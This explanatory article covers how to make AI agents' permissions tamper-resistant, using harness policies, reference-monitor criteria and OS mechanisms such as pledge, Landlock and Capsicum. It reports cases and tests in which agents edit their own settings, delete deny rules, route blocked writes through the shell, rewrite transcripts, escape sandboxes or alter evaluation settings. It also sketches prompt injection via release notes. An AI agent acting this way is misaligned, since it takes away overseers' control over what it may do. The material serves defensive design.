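# Irrevocable and tamper-resistant permission grants for AI agents

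## What does it mean to fix an AI agent's permissions?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that gives it tools for reading and writing files, running commands, fetching web pages and using accounts. Its permissions determine which files it may write, which servers it may reach and which accounts it may use. Fixing those permissions means ensuring that neither the agent, nor a web page it reads, nor another agent it works with can widen them unnoticed. Operating system designers have faced a similar problem with programs since the 1960s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

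A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command or fetch a page. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can take hundreds of rounds.

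The harness stores the exchange as a session, which the user can close and later resume. In Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the harness resumes a session by reading the stored record from a file, according to Anthropic's glossary. An agent can also start a subagent with its own prompt and tools, which does part of the task and reports back.

Permissions take effect when the model requests a tool call and the harness checks it against a policy before running it. The policy is a set of rules and grants, and a grant records that a named party may do a stated thing under stated conditions. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends the call, works out what state the call would produce and compares that state with the policy. The monitor then either lets the tool run or blocks the call and tells the agent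 it was blocked.

Fixing an agent's permissions is different from making the model behave well. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, separates what someone can persuade a model to decide from what happens once the decision reaches the operating system. Even a well-meaning model can do damage if nothing around it limits its actions, while a harness that refuses a call blocks it even when an attacker has completely taken over the model.

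### An agent that upgrades dependencies

Most software projects use packages that other people wrote, called dependencies, and someone has to switch to newer versions from time to time. Suppose a developer gives this job to an agent. The agent reads the project's repository to see which packages the code uses, then checks a package registry (a server that distributes packages) for newer versions. It changes the version numbers in a working copy of the code, runs the tests and fixes whatever broke. A person then reviews the result.

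The policy for this job grants the agent permission to read the repository, write to the working copy and reach that one registry. The agent may not publish code or edit its own policy.

The main difficulty arises even in a routine package upgrade. To upgrade sensibly, the agent has to read release notes written by strangers, and those notes go into the same prompt as the developer's instructions.

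### Four properties that come apart

A one-way restriction is a reduction of permissions that the restricted party cannot undo. If P(t) is the set of actions open to the agent at step t, then P(t+1) must be a subset of P(t), whatever the agent does. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a system by Zhu and Wang that treats the user's stated intent as a session policy, which can only reduce the authority the agent's credentials carry. If a developer asked only for upgrades, the agent could not publish during that session, even if the developer's own credentials allowed it.

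Tamper resistance is how hard it is for the agent to alter the record and the checking program. Tamper evidence is weaker, since the agent can alter the record but not without detection. ARM, the monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026), has some of each. It runs in a separate process from the model and uses permission tokens that do not change after creation, so the agent has no way to rewrite them. Each entry in its hash-chained log depends on a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. The separate process probably provides most of the protection, because "immutable" objects in a programming language mainly guard against accidental changes by code in the same process.

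Revocability means that someone entitled to withdraw a permission can actually do so. It gets the least attention. *Always-On Agents* found that authority figured in only 72 of the 435 works it covered. Those works described many mechanisms to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them or let them expire.

A system can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose the upgrading agent's policy includes a rule that permissions can only shrink, but the policy is a file in the working copy, so the agent can edit it and remove the rule. A good log would reveal the edit, perhaps an hour after the code went public. Moving the file out of the agent's reach prevents the edit, but a tired user might still approve a wider grant at a prompt. And a policy that nobody can change becomes a serious problem if the registry starts serving malicious packages.

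The word "irrevocable" adds to this confusion because it has two senses. In one, the agent gives up a permission and can never get it back. In the other, someone grants a permission and can never withdraw it, as with a signed pass that a server accepts, without checking with the issuer, until it expires. The first limits the agent, while the second limits the people who are supposed to control the agent and is more often a hazard than a goal, which is why methods of revocation matter. Most of what follows concerns the first sense.

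A restriction made "for good" also needs a scope, usually one session. A session-long restriction does little if the agent can open a new session. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) prevents this by letting only the issuer of permissions create sessions, and only when the agent's owner starts a task. Subagents inherit the session's history. The design forbids any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside world. It counts past access as well as current access, because the agent still has a secret file's contents after losing access to the file.

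### Fixed against whom?

No permission is fixed against everybody, since somebody has to set it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) has a small formal model that illustrates this. The monitor's state is a set C of tools that the agent may use. A trusted input can add tools to C. Reading untrusted text removes a set of tools that the designer chose beforehand, and can never add any. Under this policy, a web page can only reduce the agent's permissions, but the user can still expand them.

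Six parties matter for most agents. In the table, the operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is accountable for it, and the provider is the company that trained the model.

| Party | Widen the policy? | Narrow it? | Read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Text that steers the agent | No | Only by triggering a rule set in advance | No |
| Another agent | No | Only for subagents it starts | Only the part that concerns it |
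| The user | Up to the operator's limit | Yes | Yes |
| The operator | Yes, from outside the session | Yes | Yes |
| The model's provider | No | Yes, through general rules for the model | Only if the operator shares it |

An agent can read its policy without being able to change it. Letting it do so is mostly practical, because a model whose prompt describes its limits should waste fewer calls on forbidden actions. Codex includes such a description, as Bolin explains.

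Text that an agent reads must never be able to widen its permissions. In *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, grants take effect only through channels that belong to the operator, so an attacker can't widen the agent's permissions by writing something in a document. Letting text trigger a narrowing of permissions is safer, but it can stop the agent from finishing its work. If an agent upgrading packages lost access to the registry every time it read release notes, it would stop after the first package, and anyone could sabotage the upgrade by planting text. Another agent should be treated much the same way as text, except that it may hold permissions of its own and pass some of them to a subagent.

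The division of authority between user and operator is less settled. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives each agent a baseline that it holds at rest, an envelope that its owner sets, and a ceiling that the organisation's security staff control. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) has the user issue the ceiling instead. Inside a company the first arrangement seems right, because an employee should not be able to lift a limit that protects everyone else. Claude Code has a version of this, in which an organisation can impose managed settings that users and projects cannot override. On a developer's own laptop, the user and operator are the same person. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* also rules out raising the ceiling on evidence from the agent's own run. Some designs let an agent earn more autonomy through good performance, but that autonomy has to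 stay below a ceiling that performance cannot raise.

The provider has a different kind of power. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by source: root rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, then guidelines that context alone can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the hard rules at the top, which neither users nor developers can override, as mostly prohibitions. So a provider can narrow what its models do for every customer at once, but it should not grant an agent access to a customer's repository. In practice, these roles can overlap. Anthropic supplies both the model and the harness of Claude Code, and delivers some organisations' managed settings from its own servers. Those customers are trusting Anthropic not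 to widen the policy, which protects them less than preventing it from doing so.

### Anderson's three criteria

The standard test for a mechanism that guards permissions dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which set out what the US Air Force would need to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach data that the account does not cover. Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) credited the idea to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning.

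The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because it offers no protection if the party it checks can alter it. It must always be invoked, because any program allowed to skip it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson then applied these requirements to a commercial system of the time, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to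 verify. The system also fell short on tamper resistance, since several teams had already broken in.

Now suppose the developer's only safeguard is to write "do not publish code" in the upgrading agent's prompt. The harness does not check this rule when it executes a call, so the rule only makes the model less likely to request a call that publishes code. The rule can also be lost. When a session grows too long for the model to process, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation may not survive.

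The rule is not tamper-proof either, because it sits in the same input as the release notes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), points out that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and that current defences try to add that distinction. Text in the notes can therefore override the rule. The rule also cannot be verified, because it relies on a neural network and nobody can check how the network would respond to every possible input.

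Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, graded eleven kinds of defence on Anderson's three criteria, which are resistance to bypass, resistance to tampering, and verifiability. Prompt rules failed all three. Methods that train the model to rank instructions, or to keep them apart from data, earned partial credit for resisting bypass and failed the other two. All seven defences outside the model passed on bypass and tampering, but only three fully passed on verifiability. The grades are based on arguments about design rather than on tested attacks, though the argument against prompt rules is hard to dispute. Training still helps because it makes bad requests rarer. But it does not fix a permission, because a fixed permission must hold every time, and OpenAI acknowledged in the *Model Spec* that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

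The check therefore belongs in the harness or below it. In Claude Code, the harness enforces the permission rules, and Anthropic states that prompt text affects only what the model tries to do. Li and colleagues call placement outside the model "necessary but not sufficient", and their tests of deployed agents support this. One problem is incomplete coverage. A Claude Code rule against a command matches the command's text, so it can miss the same program invoked in a different form, and Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary". Codex's sandbox, at least as Bolin described it in January 2026, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

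The policy can also be wrong. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent policies with a partly machine-proved checker, acknowledges that its monitor cannot enforce a rule that the policy lacks. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumed an honest policy author and left authoring mistakes unaddressed. The upgrading agent's short policy could contain two such mistakes. Package registries commonly accept uploads as well as downloads, so an agent allowed to reach the registry may also be able to publish to it, unless the harness blocks uploads or the agent lacks the credential for them. And if the policy file is inside the working copy, an agent allowed to write there can also edit the policy.

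## How do an agent's permissions get changed without anyone deciding it?

Permissions change most directly when an agent can edit its own policy file. If a rule blocks a step the agent needs, the agent can change the rule, and the harness then checks calls against a policy that no person chose. In *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* (Bosch, 2026), a user describes Claude Code deleting deny rules to carry out a request that those rules blocked. This is one person's account, and the request was ambiguous enough to be read as an order. But if an agent can change its settings whenever a message seems to ask for it, its limits depend on how the model interprets the message. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), the company found in July 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had changed the evaluation's settings.

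Another agent on the same machine may also change an agent's permissions. Coding agents from different companies often run under one user account, so an agent whose harness protects its own settings may still be able to write to another agent's. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that coding agents could loosen their own settings, and later that they could loosen each other's (Willison, 2025, *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*).

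Permissions can also widen while the policy file stays the same, for example when an approval outlasts the content it covered. Suppose the developer lets the upgrading agent run the project's tests without asking each time. Running the tests also runs the packages, which the agent's job is to replace with newer versions. After each upgrade, the old approval covers code the developer had not seen when giving it. Li and colleagues describe the same weakness in agent extensions. A tool's description can change after installation, and so can a skill, which is a package of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. A user who approved the harmless version may then be running a malicious one.

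A rule can also permit actions that nobody considered. The user approves one action, but the harness applies the approval to a whole set of similar actions. Li and colleagues call current permission rules coarse for this reason. The upgrading agent's registry access is one example, since it may include uploads.

Permissions also accumulate. If the *i*-th approval adds a set *Rᵢ* of actions, after *k* approvals the agent holds *R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₖ*, which shrinks only if grants expire or somebody removes them. The developer may let the agent read a file of credentials to fix a failing test, then let it fetch any web page a month later. Each approval is sensible on its own, but together they let the agent send the credentials to a stranger. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* forbids this kind of combination within a session. Checking each prompt more carefully would not help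 much, because neither prompt looks dangerous. The defences that Li and colleagues reviewed for this problem also check single actions. Removing an extension may not undo the accumulation either, since the settings it wrote can stay behind.

The evidence on stale, broad and accumulated approvals is thinner than the evidence on edited settings. Li and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from documentation and design, and did not test them. Such approvals may still widen permissions more than edited settings do in everyday use, because this can happen without an attacker or a misbehaving agent whenever a user approves requests and doesn't revisit them.

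### Tests of three coding agents

Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on three command-line coding agents: Claude Code (version 2.1.289), Codex CLI (0.160.0) and Google's Gemini CLI (0.62.0). All three used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. Each run started in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and no internet access. Nobody was present to answer prompts. The researchers tested each permission mode separately: default, an intermediate mode called edits, and bypass, the least restricted.

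In the scripted runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, so these runs show what the harness blocks regardless of what a model might choose to do. In the real-model runs, the model made the choices, and the researchers ran each combination of agent and test five times. They judged the results by inspecting the container because tool output could mislead. For example, one tool reported a deletion that the harness had refused. Five successes in five runs still leave a lot of room for exceptions, since the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate reaches down to 57%.

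These results bear most directly on permissions:

| Result | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote to its own settings file in bypass mode | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent wrote to its own settings file in edits mode | No | No | 5 of 5 |
| File tool refused to write outside the workspace in bypass mode | No | No | Yes |
| Real model reached an internal server | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
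| Agent rewrote its own transcript in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subagent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Li and colleagues showed that the settings file is writable, but did not test whether the harness then applies the new settings. Harnesses load their configuration when a session starts, so an edit might take effect only in the next session. An agent in bypass mode also has few limits left to remove. The danger is that a developer uses bypass once, for a quick job, and later opens an ordinary session with settings that the agent has changed. Gemini CLI's result in edits mode is more worrying, because the agent is still supposed to be restricted in that mode.

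A second weakness is that checks are built into individual tools. In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the workspace, the folder the agent is supposed to work in, but the shell, a tool that runs arbitrary commands, had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the model completed the write through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Claude Code and Gemini CLI also checked destinations in their web-fetching tools but not in the shell. This can happen without bad intent, because the model receives a refusal as ordinary text, much like any other failed call, and coding agents are useful largely because they try another way after a failure.

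In the stricter modes, Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt did hold. A sandbox around the whole process has an advantage over separate checks because it covers every tool at once. But it can still fail if programs outside the sandbox trust the agent's output. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, writes in SC Media (2026) that the company's researchers presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes involving popular coding tools. The escapes came from interactions between the restricted agent and trusted software outside the sandbox. The working copy in the upgrading example is an obvious place for such interactions, since the developer's other programs read what the agent writes there.

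Subagents had the same access as their parent agents in all 45 runs, which covered nine combinations of agent and permission mode. The runs were scripted, so the repetition adds little evidence, but the lack of exceptions across nine combinations points to a common design choice. A subagent that only has to summarise release notes doesn't need to write outside the workspace, but it can if its parent can, without anyone deciding to grant that permission. In Codex CLI, a subagent's report could also carry a forged sender label that looked the same as a real one. The researchers checked only the label, not whether it changed what the parent model did.

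Credentials spread in a similar way. Under all three harnesses, a process could read secrets from the environment of another process run by the same user. The environment is the set of values a program receives when it starts. An agent whose policy lists one registry and no publishing rights might therefore still be able to read a publishing credential. When the researchers asked the real model to read such a secret, it printed the value in nine of 15 runs. Under Gemini CLI, it masked the secret every time. The researchers attributed this to the model, because no harness prevented the reading.

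Some harnesses let a second model approve actions in place of a person. Li and colleagues tested two of these monitors, in Claude Code and Codex CLI, by simulating five kinds of failure, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection. Both monitors blocked the action every time, as they should. Codex CLI's monitor approved 30 of 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. But both monitors read text that the agent controls, and Codex CLI stored the verdict in a file that the agent could write to. The researchers deliberately did not look for inputs that would get a harmful action approved, so it is unclear how easily an agent could get one past either monitor.

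The stored record of a session is another weak point. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because of a command filter that was not meant to protect the transcript. When the researchers resumed sessions containing a forged record, all three harnesses presented it to the model as a message from the user in all 24 runs. They ignored forgeries in the wrong format, so they were checking the record's format but not its origin. A forged message does not change the harness's rules, but it may contain an approval that the user never gave, and the model gets no sign that it is forged.

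Resuming a session did not restore its permission mode. This is safer if the earlier session ran in bypass, but less safe if the user had chosen something stricter than the default. A scheduled task survived a resume in Claude Code, although it did not run when due during the test. Notes last even longer, since text that an agent saved in its memory files came back as instructions in the next session under all three harnesses. Notes saved at user level came back in every project. Deleting a note left its text in the transcript, so a mistaken note that the user permits some action could keep influencing the agent after the user has corrected it.

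Two of the experiments are relevant to how permissions end. In one, the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, so a model left to judge whether a grant has expired can get the answer wrong. In the other, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task whose process was still running, presumably with whatever access it had before.

### What carried over from operating systems

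The experiments were part of a larger comparison, in which Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks and looked for their counterparts in current agents. They judged that 11 had carried over intact and 65 were missing. Another 26 were present but weakened, because the protection depends on the model complying with it or on a check that another path bypasses. The remaining 14 worked differently enough that the old reasoning no longer applies.

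Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact, seven provide ordinary functions, such as reading files. The other four are protections that act at the boundary between the agent and its host: hooks (code that the harness runs when the model requests a tool call), separate memory for each process, virtual machines and sandboxes. None of the eight mechanisms for identity and privilege carried over intact. The researchers found no counterpart to a read-only configuration, which would have prevented the settings edits described above.

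The count is only a rough guide to security, because a missing debugger counts as much as a missing permission check. "Missing" also means only that the researchers found no counterpart in the documentation and literature, and they assigned 84 of the verdicts by analysis alone. But experiments on 25 mechanisms changed only two verdicts, both from missing to weakened, so more testing probably wouldn't change the overall picture.

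The explanation offered for the gap is persuasive. Operating systems acquired their protections over decades, each against a specific threat, on the assumption that a running program might be hostile. Agents acquired the matching functions in about three years, and their designers treated the model as a cooperative component.

### Does better behaviour lessen the need for enforcement?

Models have become more cooperative. Anthropic ran its Claude models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure was 21% for Mythos 5.1, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. This is a large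 improvement on a demanding test, since most of the tasks could be finished only by escaping the sandbox.

A 3.1% rate across 1,800 scenarios means about 56 violations. If each blocked task carried an independent 3.1% chance of a violation, an agent would have even odds of crossing the boundary at least once after 22 such tasks, because 1 − 0.969²² ≈ 0.5. After 100, the chance would be about 96%. Real attempts are not independent, and the rate per job should be far lower because ordinary work seldom puts the only solution outside the sandbox. But an organisation running thousands of agents would still see violations.

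It is also uncertain how well the figure predicts behaviour outside tests. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the same model with different safeguards, more often said they suspected a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low. That may well be right, but a judgement about the model as a whole doesn't show that any particular settings file is safe from edits.

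An agent's behaviour depends on the harness as well as the model. In tests by Li and colleagues, the same model reached an internal server in every run under Codex CLI but never tried under Claude Code. The researchers suspect differences in prompts, available tools and tool descriptions, though they did not separate these factors. A low violation rate might therefore not hold in another harness, or with another model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an unreleased research prototype was the main driver of OpenAI's July incident, and the models in that evaluation ran without the company's deployed cyber safeguards, system prompts or automatic review. An organisation that relaxes its checks because its current model behaves well would have to reconsider them whenever it changes models.

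No policy covers everything, so an agent's good habits prevent some damage where no check exists. Most of the file-writing tools that Li and colleagues tested would overwrite a change that someone else had just made. The change still survived in all 99 valid real-model runs, because the model reread the file first or added to the end of it. The agents also ignored a false date in a note in all 30 runs, because they checked the system clock. But these habits are unreliable, and the agents did accept false times from a tool.

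Making agents behave better helps much less with stale, broad and accumulated approvals, because an agent that uses them is following its policy. A careful agent might notice that the packages had changed since the developer approved the tests, and ask again. But it cannot know what the developer had in mind when approving, and if it asked about every such doubt, the user would soon start approving everything.

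Karliner argues that an agent should never be able to grant itself authority just because an action would help it finish a task. Karliner's company sells agent security, but the argument fits the case of the deleted deny rules, where the agent was trying to help. Failures can also be expensive. Karliner says that in late August OpenAI reported significant engineering costs and delayed research after the July incident, and that its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

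Better model behaviour makes it easier to keep rules strict. If a model rarely requests forbidden actions, the harness seldom has to interrupt it, so the user sees fewer prompts and has more attention for each one.

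## How can a running program give up permissions for good?

An operating system can limit an agent more strongly than a settings file that the agent can rewrite. It lets a program give up permissions it no longer needs, and after that neither the program nor anyone who takes control of it can get them back. The Unix-like systems OpenBSD, Linux and FreeBSD each do this differently, and some of their methods suit agents much better than others.

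A running program, or process, can compute in its own memory but can't reach the disk, the network or another process directly. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, the process gives the kernel the file's path. The kernel checks that the process may open the file, then returns a file descriptor, a number the process uses for later reads and writes. The kernel doesn't normally repeat the check at each read, so a process can keep using an open file after losing the right to open it.

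The fork system call copies the current process, including its open descriptors, and the exec system call replaces the program in a process with a different one. When an agent runs a command, the harness typically calls fork, and the copy then calls exec to run the command. A restriction meant for the agent's commands has to survive both calls.

### OpenBSD's pledge and unveil

The manual page *pledge(2)* describes an OpenBSD call that divides the operations open to programs into about three dozen groups, called promises. The promise "stdio" covers memory management and work on files that are already open, "rpath" covers opening files to read them, and "inet" covers Internet connections. A program lists the promises it will need, and everything else becomes unavailable at once, with no separate locking step. Later calls can drop more promises, but an attempt to add one fails.

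Most violations kill the process with a signal it cannot catch. This is harsh but reasonable, since a program that exceeds the limits it set for itself is either buggy or compromised. A program can request an error code instead of being killed.

Under pledge, a promise to read files covers every file that the user can read. A hijacked browser could therefore still go after the user's login keys, which is why a second call, unveil, is needed, according to OpenBSD slides on the Chrome browser. OpenBSD's *unveil* explains that the first use hides the whole file system except for one named path, which the program can make available for reading, writing, executing, or creating and removing files. Further calls add more paths.

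A program can call unveil again to widen its access to files, or "open it up more", as OpenBSD's slides put it. The restrictions become final when the program calls unveil with two null arguments or makes a pledge that omits the "unveil" promise. After that, trying to use a hidden path returns "no such file", and using a visible path in a way that isn't permitted returns "permission denied". The process keeps running in both cases.

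Both restrictions end when a process calls exec to run a new program. OpenBSD (2017) explained in a conference talk that pledge works this way because many programs, such as command shells, start other programs and would be impossible to restrict if everything they started had to stay within the same limits. For example, OpenBSD's shell cannot open network connections, but it can start commands that do. The new program should then call pledge itself.

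That works when the same developers maintain both programs, but a stranger who writes test code has no reason to call pledge. A harness can instead use pledge's second argument, execpromises, to fix the promises that the next program starts with. Setting it also stops the process from starting set-user-ID programs, which run with their owner's rights (often the administrator's) instead of the caller's. OpenBSD documents no such argument for unveil, and warns against hiding files from programs that weren't written with that in mind. So a harness on OpenBSD can make test code run without network access but, going by the manual, can't use unveil to keep that code away from the rest of the user's files.

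### Linux's three mechanisms

Linux uses a flag, a filter and a set of rules to let a running program give up permissions for good. Once a process sets the flag, no_new_privs, exec no longer grants any privilege that the process could not have used without exec. A set-user-ID program still starts, but without its extra rights. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, every later child inherits the flag and nothing can unset it. The flag does not take away anything the process already holds or stop another process from passing it an open file.

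A process can restrict its own system calls with a seccomp filter, a small program that the kernel runs on every system call the process makes from then on. The filter receives the call's number, the processor type and up to six numeric arguments, and returns a verdict. Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* lists the possible verdicts, which include killing the process, returning an error, asking a supervisor process to decide and allowing the call. A process can't remove a filter once it is installed, but it can add more if the existing ones allow it, and the kernel applies the strictest verdict.

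An ordinary process must set no_new_privs before it installs a filter. Without this rule, a malicious user could install a filter that falsely reports success whenever a program tries to give up administrator rights, and then start a set-user-ID program. That program would keep running with full rights, even though its attempt to drop them had appeared to succeed.

A filter can't tell one file from another, because it receives only the memory address of the file's path, not the text of the path. The kernel's designers chose this because the process could change the text between the check and its use. A filter can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but can't allow only the working copy. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other mechanisms.

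In practice, filters are often loose. Docker, the most common tool for running programs in containers, blocks only 44 of Linux's 300-odd system calls by default. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) confirmed this figure for a current version. It also reports that Daytona, a service for running AI-written code, starts its containers in privileged mode, which disables this filter.

The third mechanism, Landlock, restricts access to files and network ports. In *Landlock*, Salaün (2026) explains that a process first creates a ruleset naming the kinds of action to control, such as writing files or connecting over the network. Actions of those kinds will be forbidden unless a rule allows them, while kinds the ruleset leaves out are unaffected. The process then adds rules, such as one that lets it read everything under the system's program folder. Finally, it sets no_new_privs and calls landlock_restrict_self.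 The restriction then applies to the calling thread and all its later children, across fork and exec, and nobody can remove it. A forbidden file operation returns an error.

A process can repeat these steps to tighten its limits. The kernel then allows an action only if every ruleset allows it. If *A* is what the process could do at the start and *Lᵢ* is what the *i*-th ruleset allows, then after *k* rulesets the process can do only *A ∩ L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₖ*. Intersecting with another set never adds anything, so even a badly written ruleset can't give the process new permissions.

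Landlock has some gaps that matter for agents. It can't currently stop a process from changing a file's ordinary permissions or reading its size and date. It also gained rules for UDP, the protocol that carries most address lookups, only recently. Salaün's March 2026 manual covered only TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, but the October edition covers both. On an older kernel, a process that Landlock bars from all TCP connections can still send data out over UDP.

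On older kernels, Salaün's sample code enforces whatever rules the kernel supports, and runs without a sandbox if it supports none. That makes sense for a desktop program where the sandbox is extra protection. A harness about to run untrusted code should stop instead, because otherwise the operator will assume that limits are in place when they aren't.

Landlock makes it hard to protect an agent's policy file if the file sits in a working copy the agent may write to. Within one Landlock ruleset, a rule on a folder covers everything in it, and no other rule can take part of that access away. Protecting the file therefore requires granting access to all the neighbouring files and folders one by one. Unveil handles this better because a rule on a specific path overrides the rule on the folder above it. On either system, the simplest remedy is to keep the policy file outside the working copy.

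### FreeBSD's Capsicum

Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) designed *Capsicum* to split large applications into parts with separate permissions, which they thought existing access controls supported poorly. Capsicum takes away a process's ability to name anything new, rather than listing what the process may do. They tried it on FreeBSD's core utilities and on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome.

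A FreeBSD program can give up permissions by calling cap_enter, which has no options. Afterwards, according to FreeBSD's *cap_enter(2)*, the process can use only the descriptors it holds and a little general information about the system. It can't open a file by its path, because paths belong to a naming system that all programs share and the process can no longer access. Calling cap_enter again has no effect, and child processes start in the same restricted mode. A system call that violates the restrictions returns an error, and an administrator can make the kernel send a signal as well.

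Before entering this mode, a process can also remove rights from each descriptor, for instance leaving itself able to write to a log but not read it. It can't add rights back to a descriptor later. A descriptor then works as a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and authorises its use.

Of these mechanisms, only Capsicum can enforce the upgrading agent's policy of allowing one package registry. Pledge can only allow or forbid Internet connections as a whole. Landlock's network rules specify a port but not a server, so allowing the usual HTTPS port for the registry also allows almost every other website. Seccomp can't read the server's address for the same reason that it can't read a path. A Capsicum process can keep one connection to the registry open without being able to open another. But package managers normally open their own connections, so someone would have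 to adapt them. On Linux, a harness could instead block the agent's network access completely and run a separate process that fetches packages from the registry.

### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Can the process loosen it? | Survives fork? | Survives exec? | Covers files already open? | How fine is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pledge | No | Yes | Only through execpromises | No, "stdio" leaves them usable | About three dozen groups of operations |
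| unveil | Yes, until locked | Yes | No | No | Single files and folders |
| no_new_privs | No | Yes | Yes | No | One on-off flag |
| seccomp | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, by blocking reads or writes | Single system calls and their numeric arguments |
| Landlock | No | Yes | Yes | No | Files, folders and network ports |
| Capsicum | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by trimming descriptors | Single open files and connections |

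When an OpenBSD process forks, the kernel copies its pledge and unveil restrictions to the child, although the manuals describe only what happens at exec. Under Capsicum, a process in capability mode can't use the ordinary version of exec, which needs a path, but it can use a variant that starts a program from an open descriptor. FreeBSD recommends this variant because a process that merely enters capability mode keeps everything it had in memory, which may include secrets.

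For a harness that runs other people's programs, the column on exec matters most. Landlock and seccomp suit this because the programs don't have to cooperate or know about the restriction. Pledge and unveil mainly help a program's author limit the damage if an attacker takes over the program.

### Upgrading packages in the right order

Suppose the upgrading agent has chosen new versions of three packages and wants to run the project's tests. The tests will run code that the developer has never seen. On Linux, the harness could start a small launcher process that works in this order:

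1. Download the new packages into the working copy, and open a log file for the results.
2. Close every descriptor that the tests don't need, and clear any passwords or keys from the environment.
3. Set no_new_privs.
4. Apply a Landlock ruleset that allows reading the system's libraries and writing to the working copy, with no network access.
5. Install a seccomp filter that removes system calls the tests have no use for.
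6. Execute the tests.

The tests can then damage the working copy, which a person reviews anyway, but little else.

The most serious mistake is to run the tests before applying the restrictions. The tests would then start with all of the developer's permissions. Restricting the launcher afterward would not help, because Landlock covers only the calling thread and the children it creates later. Any background process that the tests had already started would stay unrestricted.

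Restricting too early is safer than restricting too late, but annoying. If step 4 comes before step 1, the download fails because the launcher has no network access. The danger is that someone fixes this by allowing network access for the whole run. OpenBSD's developers faced the same problem when they added pledge to existing programs. They often solved it by moving the steps that need broad permissions to the start, which they call hoisting.

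Skipping step 2 is harder to notice because everything appears to work. Suppose the harness had opened the developer's publishing credential earlier and never closed it. The tests inherit the open descriptor. Landlock does not apply to files opened before the restriction, so the tests can read the credential even though the ruleset forbids opening the file.

Steps 3 to 5 also have to come in that order. If an ordinary process applies a Landlock ruleset without no_new_privs, the call fails, and a launcher that ignores the error runs the tests without the ruleset. Recent versions of Landlock have an option that sets no_new_privs and applies the ruleset in one call. The seccomp filter comes last because a strict one would probably block the calls that set up Landlock.

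A one-way restriction suits a job that needs fewer permissions as it goes on, but an agent upgrading packages may need network access again. If the tests fail because two packages conflict, the agent has to return to the registry for another version, but the restricted process can't regain network access. So the harness has to keep a less restricted parent process, which starts a new launcher for each round. Chrome on OpenBSD is similarly split into five types of process, each with its own pledge. The type that draws web pages can read files but can't open an Internet connection.

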